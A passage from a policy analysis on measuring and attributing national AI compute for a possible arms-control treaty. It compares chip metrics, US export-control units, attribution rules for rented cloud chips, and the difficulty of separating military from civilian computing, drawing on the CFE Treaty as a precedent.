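Communication between chips matters because this model's trillion parameters fill at least 13 H100s, and a standard H100 server has eight. Chips within a server exchange data over fast links, but traffic between servers usually goes over a network about nine times slower, so chips may have to wait for each other's results. Nvidia has since sold racks that join 72 chips with fast links, and Google similarly joins thousands of TPUv7s. A buyer that moves from eight-chip servers to such systems can gain more capacity to run very large models than the chips' peak speeds suggest. These larger groups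 of linked chips, together with faster and larger memory, probably explain most of the gap between Li's two growth rates.

A unit based on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read their memory, would give the H20s in the hypothetical country much more weight. Each reads about 4 terabytes per second, more than an H100, so together they have 39 per cent of the country's bandwidth but only 8 per cent of its H100-equivalents. A country with only these 30,000 H20s would have more chips and more bandwidth than a country with only the 20,000 H100s, but less than a quarter of the H100-equivalents.

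But bandwidth doesn't work for every chip either. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a forum post, points out that some chips, such as Groq's, have no high-bandwidth memory. They keep data on the processor and can move it at 150 terabytes per second, many times faster than a B200. A total based only on high-bandwidth memory would count them as zero. Memory capacity is also a poor guide to output. Elmeleegy (2026), in *More Performance From Every Byte*, an Nvidia blog post, reports that memory per chip rose only about 3 per cent between two recent Nvidia systems, while output per dollar on an agentic test rose by up to 30 times. This is a manufacturer's best case, and output per dollar also depends on prices, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from elsewhere in the system.

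An index like Li's is probably a better guide to inference than any single specification. But someone has to choose the test models and the length of their notes, and a different choice could change the ranking of chips. Inspectors can calculate H100-equivalents from a list of chips and their data sheets. It would be sensible for a declaration to use H100-equivalents and list memory bandwidth separately, as the CFE Treaty counted tanks and helicopters separately. Inspectors could then at least identify a country that had bought its chips for memory.

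### How quickly a total goes out of date

Epoch AI estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent range of 2.7 to 4.1. The estimate is based on compute sold each quarter rather than on the accumulated stock. But if sales keep growing at the same rate, the stock eventually will too, because recent sales make up most of it.

Growth has slowed since the start of that period. Epoch AI's more recent figures show quarterly sales of compute growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Annual growth of 2.5- to 3.3-fold therefore seems a fair range for now.

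The earlier formula for tanks gives the true total after *t* years as the reported total multiplied by *G* to the power *t*, where *G* is the yearly growth factor, 1 + *g*. The table lists this multiplier for reports of different ages.

| Age of report | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | Growth of 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.8 |
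| 1 year | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 10.9 |

At the faster rate, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 1.8, and a year-old figure by a factor of 3.3. The CFE Treaty's reporting schedule would hardly work for compute. In the 17 days between the yearly report and the date it described, a stock of compute would grow by 4 to 6 per cent, about as much as the number of British tanks changed in a year. Every 29 to 38 days, a country whose compute grew at the world's rate would pass the 10 per cent change at which the treaty requires a special notice.

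Comparisons between countries stay accurate for longer than the totals, provided both figures have the same date. If two countries both triple their compute, the ratio between them doesn't change. The American share was 72 per cent of all the compute delivered since 2022 and 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to 何, so it has moved fairly slowly. Different dates can badly distort a comparison. If two countries have identical and growing stocks, but one reports in January and the other in July, the second will appear to have 60 to 80 per cent more.

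The unit also affects the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The combined computing power of those shipments doubled, because more of the chips were powerful models. A register of chip numbers would go out of date more slowly than a register of compute, but only because it would leave out improvements in the chips. Neither would show progress in algorithms, which lets developers do more with the same compute.

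### Chips that are not running

Not every chip sold is in use. Epoch AI tries to count chips that manufacturers have delivered, but these may not be installed and running in a data centre for weeks or months. Some sellers also record a sale when they deliver chips to a company that assembles servers, so there is a further delay before the final customer gets them. You and colleagues estimated that Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a million Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designed itself. They reasoned that Amazon had very likely obtained that many for the site, but they had not confirmed that all of them were running.

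The stock of compute is growing so fast that if every chip took three months to start work, 20 to 26 per cent of the compute delivered so far would still be idle. Two honest governments could therefore differ by a quarter if one counted deliveries and the other counted working chips. The count of working chips shows what a country can do today, but deliveries are a better guide to what it can do in a few months.

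Counting retired chips adds little error to the total, for now. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them because it considers them a small part of a rapidly growing stock. If compute grows *G*-fold a year, the share more than *t* years old is 1 divided by *G* to the power *t*. At 2.5-fold growth, chips over four years old therefore provide less than 3 per cent of the total. Even if their owners had scrapped all of them, the error would be small compared with the error from using a two-month-old report.

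Retiring old chips lowers a count of chips by a larger share than it lowers total compute. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 702,000 A100s in 2022, or 221,000 H100-equivalents, and 521,000 B200s in the first quarter of 2025, or 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Scrapping all those A100s would remove more chips than that quarter's B200s added, but only about a sixth as much compute.

Chip failures are also too rare to change the total much. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It traced 148 of them to faulty chips and another 72 to the chips' memory. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9 per cent a year. Many faults don't destroy the chip, so the real rate was probably lower.

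These effects would grow if the AI boom slowed. If the stock grew by only 20 per cent a year, chips over four years old would provide almost half the compute, and a total that ignored retired chips could be about twice the real one. States would then need to report removals as well as additions, as they did for tanks.

### How US export rules outgrew their units

The United States has had to measure unlike computers for decades because its export rules require a licence for powerful ones. In the 1990s it used composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula multiplied a processor's speed by 1/3 + *w*/96, where *w* is the number of bits in each number the processor works on. A 64-bit operation therefore counted as one, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and an 8-bit operation as five-twelfths. Under TPP, an 8-bit operation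 counts for only an eighth as much as a 64-bit one.

CTP was also meant to account for communication between processors. In a large machine with several processors, each processor after the first counted for at most three-quarters of its speed, and for less if slow links joined them. This was a reasonable way to rate a single computer, but it meant that CTP was not additive. Two separate computers with a CTP of 1,000 each would total 2,000, but one machine containing both processors would have a CTP of at most 1,750. A national total would therefore have depended on how manufacturers grouped processors into machines.

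The limits went up repeatedly. In 1994 the government raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The next year it announced a system that divided countries into four groups, each with its own limits. The table shows the limits above which a seller needed a licence for the group that included China, Russia and India.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
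|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, and five of the increases came within two and a half years. Ordinary business computers kept reaching the old limits, so the government had to raise them or require licences for machines that anyone could buy. Congress required a 180-day wait before such changes took effect, so the limits announced in July 1999 applied only from January 2000, shortly before the President announced the next ones.

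Even after the limits were raised, GAO concluded in December 2000 that MTOPS was an outdated basis for export controls. It also found that the controls applied to individual computers and did not account for buyers who linked many weaker ones together.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops. APP counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. The formula multiplies their rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, and by 2018 the department had raised it to 29.

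APP suited scientific computing, such as weather forecasting and weapons simulation, where small rounding errors can build up. AI needs much less precision, and chip designers have taken advantage of this. A B300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but about a fiftieth as many 64-bit ones. A country that replaced its H100s with the same number of B300s would report a 98 per cent fall in APP while greatly increasing its capacity for AI.

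The Commerce Department therefore adopted another measure for AI chips in October 2022, operations per second multiplied by bit length, and named it TPP a year later. The limit was 4,800, just below the A100's 4,992, and it applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links, which it could sell to China without a licence. The department removed the condition on links in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below another limit of 2,400.

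The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which made it useful for inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and this time it defined the restricted chips by their memory bandwidth and links. The January 2026 rules on reviewing sales to China set limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

A limit on national totals would probably have similar effects. States would have a reason to buy chips that did well at the work they cared about but scored low in the treaty's unit, and the treaty's members would have to renegotiate the unit. Old totals would then be hard to compare with new ones, because nobody can convert a stock recorded only in MTOPS into TPP without knowing which processors it contained. States could avoid this by reporting the number of chips of each type, as they did for tanks, along with the chips' specifications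 and the date. For chips, such a list would be more useful than a total, because anyone could use it to recalculate earlier totals in the new unit.

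## Which country does a rented chip belong to?

Condition 3 requires each item to belong to one state. An army usually owns its tanks, keeps them on its own bases and drives them itself, so it is clear which state they belong to. For AI chips, ownership, location and use often point to different countries. One company owns the chips, another may run the building, and a developer on another continent uses them remotely. Before a state can declare its chips, it needs an attribution rule, which assigns each item to a country.

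### Five ways to assign a chip

There are at least five candidates:

- Location: the country where the chip stands.
- Owner: the home country of the company that owns it.
- Operator: the home country of the company that runs the data centre and decides who can log in.
- User: the home country of the developer whose work the chip does.
- Control: any country whose government can compel one of these companies, or seize the chip.

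Suppose a data centre in country B holds 100,000 H100-equivalents. A company from country A owns and operates it, and a developer from country C rents all of it. Each of the three countries also has 200,000 H100-equivalents whose nationality nobody disputes, so the total, including the data centre, is 700,000.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 200,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
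| Owner or operator | 300,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| User | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 700,000 |
| Control | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 |

Counting chips by location, owner, operator or user gives the right sum as long as all three countries use the same rule. If A declares what its companies own, B what stands on its soil and C what its developers use, the disputed chips are counted three times and the sum is 900,000. If A declares by location while B and C declare by owner, nobody counts them and the sum is 600,000. Both sums are wrong, though no government has lied. Each government would have a reason to choose a rule that excludes the disputed chips if a treaty set a ceiling, and one that includes them if it used the register to attract investors.

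Counting chips by control gives a total of 900,000 even if everyone applies the rule in the same way, because all three governments can influence the same chips. B's police can enter the building or cut the power, A's government can order its company to end the contract, and C's government can tell its developer what to run. A government's rivals may most want to know how many chips it could influence, but adding those totals across countries counts some chips more than once.

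### Owners and users in Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI estimates separately who owns AI compute and who uses it. Its ownership estimates assign chips that a developer rents from a cloud company to the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

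| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Going by the median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents but owned very little of that capacity. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a smaller company that specialises in AI), and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Two of the three largest users in the table would therefore barely appear in a list of owners.

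Yet the American total would hardly change, because the owners and users of these chips are all American. Counting by owner and counting by user give different national totals only when a chip's owner and user are from different countries. Counting by location could also change the totals, since the large American cloud companies often build data centers abroad, but Epoch AI's ownership data don't record where the chips are.

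Use is also harder to estimate from outside. The top of the estimated range for Google DeepMind's computing power is two and a half times the bottom, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI's use is easier to estimate because the company has published the electrical power of its computing fleet, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later. A government that declared its compute by user would need this kind of information from every large company, including those that have never published it.

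Some chips are rented more than once. Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and Meta while renting others from SpaceX. Suppose a small cloud company rents a chip to Microsoft, Microsoft rents it to a developer, and all three are in the same country. If each company reported all the compute it had access to, the country's total would include that chip three times. A rule that assigns chips to their users therefore has to specify that the user is the last company to rent the chip.

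A count that assigns chips to the user's country also has to treat the developer as the user. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, for around a billion users worldwide. If the person asking the question counted as the user, almost every country would be credited with a share of OpenAI's chips, and the shares would change with the time of day.

It can also be unclear who owns a chip. Outside investors or the data centre's developer may own part of the chips through a joint venture, as they do at some of xAI's sites. Owners also pledge chips as collateral for loans, so a lender in another country could take them if the owner defaults. A government may also back a project without owning it. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These made up about 15 per cent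 of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of them.

### Rentals that cross borders

A real case closely matches the example of A, B and C. Trivium China's *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was assembling more than $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia's Blackwell systems outside China through a cloud provider called Aolani. According to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*, the systems are in Malaysia and contain about 36,000 B200s. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips equal about 90,000 H100s.

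These chips are Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. The nationality of the provider, Aolani, is less clear, since Trivium China calls it Singaporean and TechRepublic calls it Malaysian. The chips' designer is American, so the US government also has a say. The arrangement complied with the export rules in force at the time because ByteDance did not import the chips into China.

Other Chinese companies have made similar arrangements to use chips abroad, which a count of chips in China would miss. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. It also cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. The ByteDance and Tencent deals together come to about 127,500 H100-equivalents, more than twice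 the computing power of all the H20s Nvidia sold in the first quarter of 2025.

Nobody seems to know how much foreign compute China rents. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on a South China Morning Post story, puts it at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) treats the current amount as unknown. By King's figures, American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips were counted by user, every 1 per cent that these companies rent to Chinese customers would move 160,000 from the American total to the Chinese one. King argues that even a modest share could already be adding more than 60 per cent to China's AI compute.

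The US government was not much better informed. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of US export controls, was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. A treaty body would have to map such rentals for every pair of countries, probably with weaker powers.

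Rentals also run in the other direction. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. If the finished cluster supplied as much compute per gigawatt as OpenAI's fleet did at the end of 2025, it would hold about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Counting chips by location would make the United Arab Emirates one of the larger AI powers because of this site, while counting them by operator would assign the whole cluster to the United States.

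### Comparing countries under different rules

Epoch AI's figure for Chinese owners leaves out compute that they rent abroad, whereas ChinaTalk's estimate of China's supply includes it. Published comparisons also don't always apply one rule to both countries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, so it counts by location for one country and by something close to use for the other.

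The way rented chips are counted can greatly change the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Suppose the United States has 700 units of compute on its soil and Chinese firms can use 100, of which 60 are in China and 40 are in American data centres. Rhodium Group's method counts the 40 rented units on both sides, which gives a ratio of 7 to 1. Counting by location alone gives 700 to 60, or nearly 12 to 1, while counting by user gives 660 to 100, or 6.6 to 1.

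The overlap could be large in one of Rhodium Group's two scenarios, in which the US government steers Chinese customers towards the big American cloud companies. In that scenario, the ratio falls from a peak of 7 in 2027 to 5 or 3 by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes. Any rented chips in the United States would raise both countries' numbers. This may be a reasonable comparison for a policymaker who wants to know how much compute each side could use, but the two numbers can't be added to give a world total or used to calculate each country's share of it.

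In the other scenario, the United States enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and stops licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. This raises the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. If the American figure is about the same in both scenarios, then roughly half of the compute available to Chinese firms in the first scenario comes through these three channels. A location rule would count smuggled chips and licensed H200s as Chinese if inspectors could find them, because they would be in China. It would not count rented chips, however good the inspectors were, because those would be in other countries.

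### Which government can compel whom

In November 2026 the United States adopted its own attribution rule. According to BIS (2026), the rule was meant to bring restrictions on remote access to chips closer to those on shipping them. Under the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

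Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s or 200 B300s, so the ByteDance deployment is far over the limit. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources over a network, to stop customers from avoiding the limit by spreading their work over many small sites. It also covers chips whose use changes after the sale, for instance when an operator replaces a Singaporean tenant with a Chinese one.

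The same rule also uses other tests. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, which is a test of location, but exempts qualifying buyers and users with an American parent company. The requirements for a chip can therefore depend on who takes delivery and who rents it, as well as on its being in Malaysia. This works for an export rule, which only determines whether a particular transaction needs a licence, but calculating a national total requires assigning each chip to one country.

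Looking through to the ultimate parent is a sensible way to deal with subsidiaries, and a treaty could copy it, but it would have some strange effects on national totals. If the company from A in the earlier example were sold to an investor from C, the owner rule would move 100,000 H100-equivalents from A's total to C's on the day the sale closed, even though every chip would still be in B.

In one respect, BIS may have a firmer hold on a Chinese company's computing in Malaysia than in Virginia. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. BIS therefore has few tools to restrict remote access to data centres on American soil.

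All this makes rented compute less secure for the tenant than compute at home. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit had 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. China's total, counted by user, could therefore drop in February 2027 without anyone moving or switching off a chip. The customers had expected something like this. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) recounts a Reuters story, based on three unnamed sources, that some Chinese companies had contacted data centre operators to reserve capacity before the rules tightened.

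### Tanks were stationed abroad too

Arms control has dealt with a similar question about tanks stationed abroad. The CFE Treaty counted American tanks in Germany as American. In November 1999 its members signed an adapted version that dealt with stationing more fully, replacing the ceilings for the two groups of states with two kinds of ceiling for individual countries. A national ceiling limited what a state's own forces held anywhere in the treaty area. A territorial ceiling limited the tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery on a state's soil, whoever held them.

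An American tank in Germany would have counted towards both the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. The national figures covered how much equipment a state had, and the territorial figures covered how much stood in one place. The two sets were not meant to be added together, so the tank would not have been double counted. The United States would have had a national ceiling but no territorial one, because none of its territory is in the treaty area.

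The adapted treaty also let a state exceed its territorial ceiling by up to 153 tanks for a temporary deployment, and by up to 459 in exceptional circumstances. Combat aircraft and attack helicopters had only national ceilings, presumably because they can cross a border in minutes. The treaty never came into force, since NATO's members made their ratification conditional on Russian withdrawals from Georgia and Moldova, but its system of counting was sound.

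Keeping separate totals by location and by owner would probably work almost as well for computing power as for tanks. Moving a large data centre's chips to another country takes trucks, aircraft and weeks of installation, and a change of owner leaves contracts and invoices. Inspectors could check the location total by visiting data centres and the ownership total by reading accounts.

Those two totals were enough for tanks because the state that held a tank also used it. Chips would need a third total, by user, which behaves more like the aircraft. A cloud company can reassign a chip to a new customer in hours, and someone watching the building would see no difference.

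Suppose the developer from C rents the 100,000 H100-equivalents for only 30 days, between two annual reports. Running at 40 per cent of a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, they would perform about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly 25 times Scher and colleagues' estimate for training DeepSeek-R1. A declaration of C's holdings on 1 January would not include any of this computation.

States could instead report average use over the year, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours rented and dividing by the hours in a year. These averages add up correctly. If twelve developers from twelve countries each rent the whole data centre for a month, each country reports about 8,300 H100-equivalents, and the sum is 100,000. But it is hard to tell from a figure of 8,300 that each developer had all 100,000 to itself for a month. Reporting each country's peak use would show this, but the peaks would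 add up to 1.2 million, twelve times the data centre's actual size. Idle chips cause a smaller mismatch. They have an owner and a location but no user, so the total of average use will normally be lower than the totals by owner and by location.

The speed of rental is perhaps less of a problem when tracking the largest customers. A developer that needs 100,000 chips can't rely on finding them free at short notice, which is why Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity in advance, and deals the size of ByteDance's take months to set up. A treaty could require cloud companies to report only contracts above a certain size, with their start and end dates. This would cover most of the compute that matters for training large models, but it would miss a customer that split its work among many small contracts, unless the cloud companies compared their records.

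Separate totals by owner, location and user would still not show how much they overlap. In the example, A would report 300,000 H100-equivalents by owner, B 300,000 by location and C 300,000 by user, and a reader couldn't tell whether the extra 100,000 in each report were the same chips. A list of large data centres, giving the location, owner, operator and main tenants of each, would be better. Readers could then add it up by whichever rule they needed, and no chip would appear twice. The CFE data sheets came close to this by recording the host state of forces stationed abroad.

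The tenant column would be the hardest to fill in correctly. A cloud company knows who pays the bill, but not necessarily who owns the customer or whether the customer is acting for a military. Its government may not know either. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its list of restricted foreign companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. A month earlier, Singapore could have honestly declared Megaspeed's chips with the right owner but the wrong country in the tenant column.

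## Can military computing be separated from civilian computing?

Condition 3 also requires that each item clearly belong to a state's armed forces. Tanks easily meet this requirement, but AI chips don't, because armed forces use the same chips as banks and film studios and often rent them from the same companies.

### How customers share a data centre

A cloud company treats the servers in a data centre as one pool and rents out shares of it. A server typically runs a hypervisor, a program that divides the machine's processors, memory and storage among several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer to its user. When one customer shuts down a virtual machine, the company's software can give the same processors to someone else. Customers with large AI jobs often rent whole servers, but software still assigns those servers without anyone having to touch the hardware.

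The same chip can summarise contracts for a law firm at two o'clock and sort drone photographs for an air force at three. Both jobs consist of multiplying large tables of numbers. Only the weights and data in the chip's memory differ, so an inspector who opened the server would find the same hardware. The best evidence of military use is the cloud company's rental records, which identify the customer but not the task.

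### The Pentagon's cloud contracts

The US armed forces rent computing in this way. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The contracts cover unclassified, secret and top secret work, and reach from the continental United States to ships and remote islands (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*).

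The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023), which lists what the companies must provide, contains several requirements that would make military chips hard to count. It describes a shared pool of machines that the provider assigns and reassigns as demand changes, and customers generally don't know exactly where their work runs.

The companies must control the hardware throughout the contract, except for portable devices that work offline. They can either own it or have an agreement with the owner that gives them unrestricted physical access. A company that loses control can lose the contract. A treaty that counted only the chips armed forces own would therefore miss nearly everything the Pentagon uses under JWCC.

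The companies must also offer the Pentagon the same hardware as their commercial customers, or its equivalent, and upgrade it at the same pace. This keeps the Pentagon from falling behind, but it leaves no military type of chip for an inspector to recognise. A virtual machine must also go from switched off to working in less than ten seconds, not counting the time its operating system takes to start.

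Each company must report every month how many physical processor cores the Pentagon is using and what percentage this is of the company's total use and capacity. The Pentagon should therefore already receive something close to a count of its rented computing. But cores are a poor unit, because an H100 has thousands of small ones while an ordinary server processor has perhaps a hundred much larger ones. Other governments also couldn't check the figures without access to the companies' records.

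The reports also cover work other than fighting, because JWCC serves the department's business operations as well as its missions. Payroll software and target analysis can both count as Pentagon use. JWCC's successor may be broader. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) describes a contract open to customers across the federal government, which would put civilian agencies and combat units under one agreement.

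Spending is no better as a measure. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reports that the new contract has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace* gives the original ceiling for the existing contracts as $9 billion, but the Pentagon had ordered only about $1 billion of services under them by September 2026, 55 per cent of it from Amazon.

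In almost four years, the Pentagon had ordered about a ninth of what the contract ceiling allowed. A rival that treated the ceiling as a measure of military computing would have overestimated it about ninefold. The true figure for AI would be lower still, because the orders also pay for storage, networks and ordinary software. The orders don't give an upper limit either, because the Pentagon has other clouds besides JWCC. *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* (Smith, 2026) reports that the US Navy placed orders with all four companies, so even one service's use is scattered.

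### Commercial models in military use

Armed forces also depend on commercial companies for models. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These companies train their models mainly for civilian customers, on chips that a count of military equipment would not include.

The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic shows that access to a model can quickly become uncertain. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one, and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills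 Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under another law.

An army that buys a tank can keep using it even after falling out with the manufacturer. The developer of a commercial model can set conditions on its use or change it, and the government can stop using it, without anyone moving a chip. Under JWCC, the Pentagon treats the supplier's control of the hardware as essential to security, but in the Anthropic case it treated the supplier's influence over the model as a threat. A declaration of military AI would therefore have to list models separately from the chips they run on, and either list could change without the other.

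China's armed forces buy from commercial suppliers too. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The contracts are weak evidence of how much computing the Chinese military uses today, but they suggest that a count limited to state-owned arms makers would miss much of its AI.

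### Four answers for one cloud region

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips in one region, and the armed forces own none of them. In a normal year the armed forces use 2 per cent of the chips on average. In a crisis they use 30 per cent, and their contract lets them demand up to 50 per cent.

| Counting rule | Military holding |
|---|---|
| Chips the armed forces own | 0 |
| Average use in a normal year | 2,000 |
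| Use in a crisis | 30,000 |
| Most the contract allows | 50,000 |

Another state would learn from the figure of 0 only that the armed forces had not bought these chips, since a country whose military never used the cloud would report the same number. Ownership is easy to check, but here it is almost unrelated to military use.

The figure of 2,000 chips measures how much computing the armed forces need for routine work. It would be useful for comparing peacetime activity, but a rival that used it to prepare for a crisis would underestimate the armed forces' computing by a factor of 15. The 2,000 chips also aren't a fixed set, because the company's software may assign the work to different ones every hour.

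A yearly average could hide a surge in military computing during a crisis, just as it could hide a developer's short, intensive rental. If the armed forces used 30,000 chips for 30 days and 2,000 for the rest of the year, their average would be about 4,300.

The crisis figure of 30,000 comes closest to what the CFE Treaty's negotiators cared about, which was the ability to launch a large attack. Before a crisis, however, it is only a forecast based on military plans, which governments are unlikely to publish. Inspectors could not confirm it by visiting the data centre on an ordinary day.

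Inspectors could check the figure of 50,000 by reading the contract. Another state would then know how many chips the armed forces are entitled to, which may be far more than they have the staff, data or software to use. Entitlements can also add up to more chips than the company has. If it promised 50 per cent of the region's 100,000 chips to the armed forces and 40 per cent to each of two other customers, expecting them not to claim them all at once, it would have promised 130,000 chips.

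The contract may not limit how many chips a government can use in an emergency. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to put defence orders first. A government with similar powers might be able to use all 100,000 chips.

The CFE Treaty generally required 42 days' notice before a tank left storage, but there is no equivalent here. The company might need to move other customers' work before the armed forces could go from 2,000 chips to 50,000, but that would take only hours or days. For a state worried about a surprise attack, the contract limit is probably the safest of the four figures, although it will usually be much too high.

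### Vaynman and Volpe's argument

Almost all military technology has some civilian use, so civilian use alone can't rule out arms control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features of a technology determine how much its civilian use complicates arms control.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from civilian to military use. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspections to detect cheating.

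Inspections are more dangerous to the state that allows them when a technology is highly integrated, meaning that the armed forces and the civilian economy both use it widely. An inspector who visits a factory to check one type of drone may also learn about many other drones and the manufacturer's trade secrets. An inspector at a uranium plant, by contrast, learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

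The two features produce four combinations, with different results for arms control:

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| High integration | Armoured vehicles and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

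Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right a "dead zone", where states need close inspections to detect cheating but can't accept them because the inspections would reveal too much. To test this, Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period because they had changed, and compared the results with the history of arms control.

Rockets show that the military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, it wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections,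 and the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles.

Military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart over time. When the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, military and scientific satellites were easy to distinguish. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a complete ban and that inspections could reveal too much about American systems.

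### Does the argument apply to compute?

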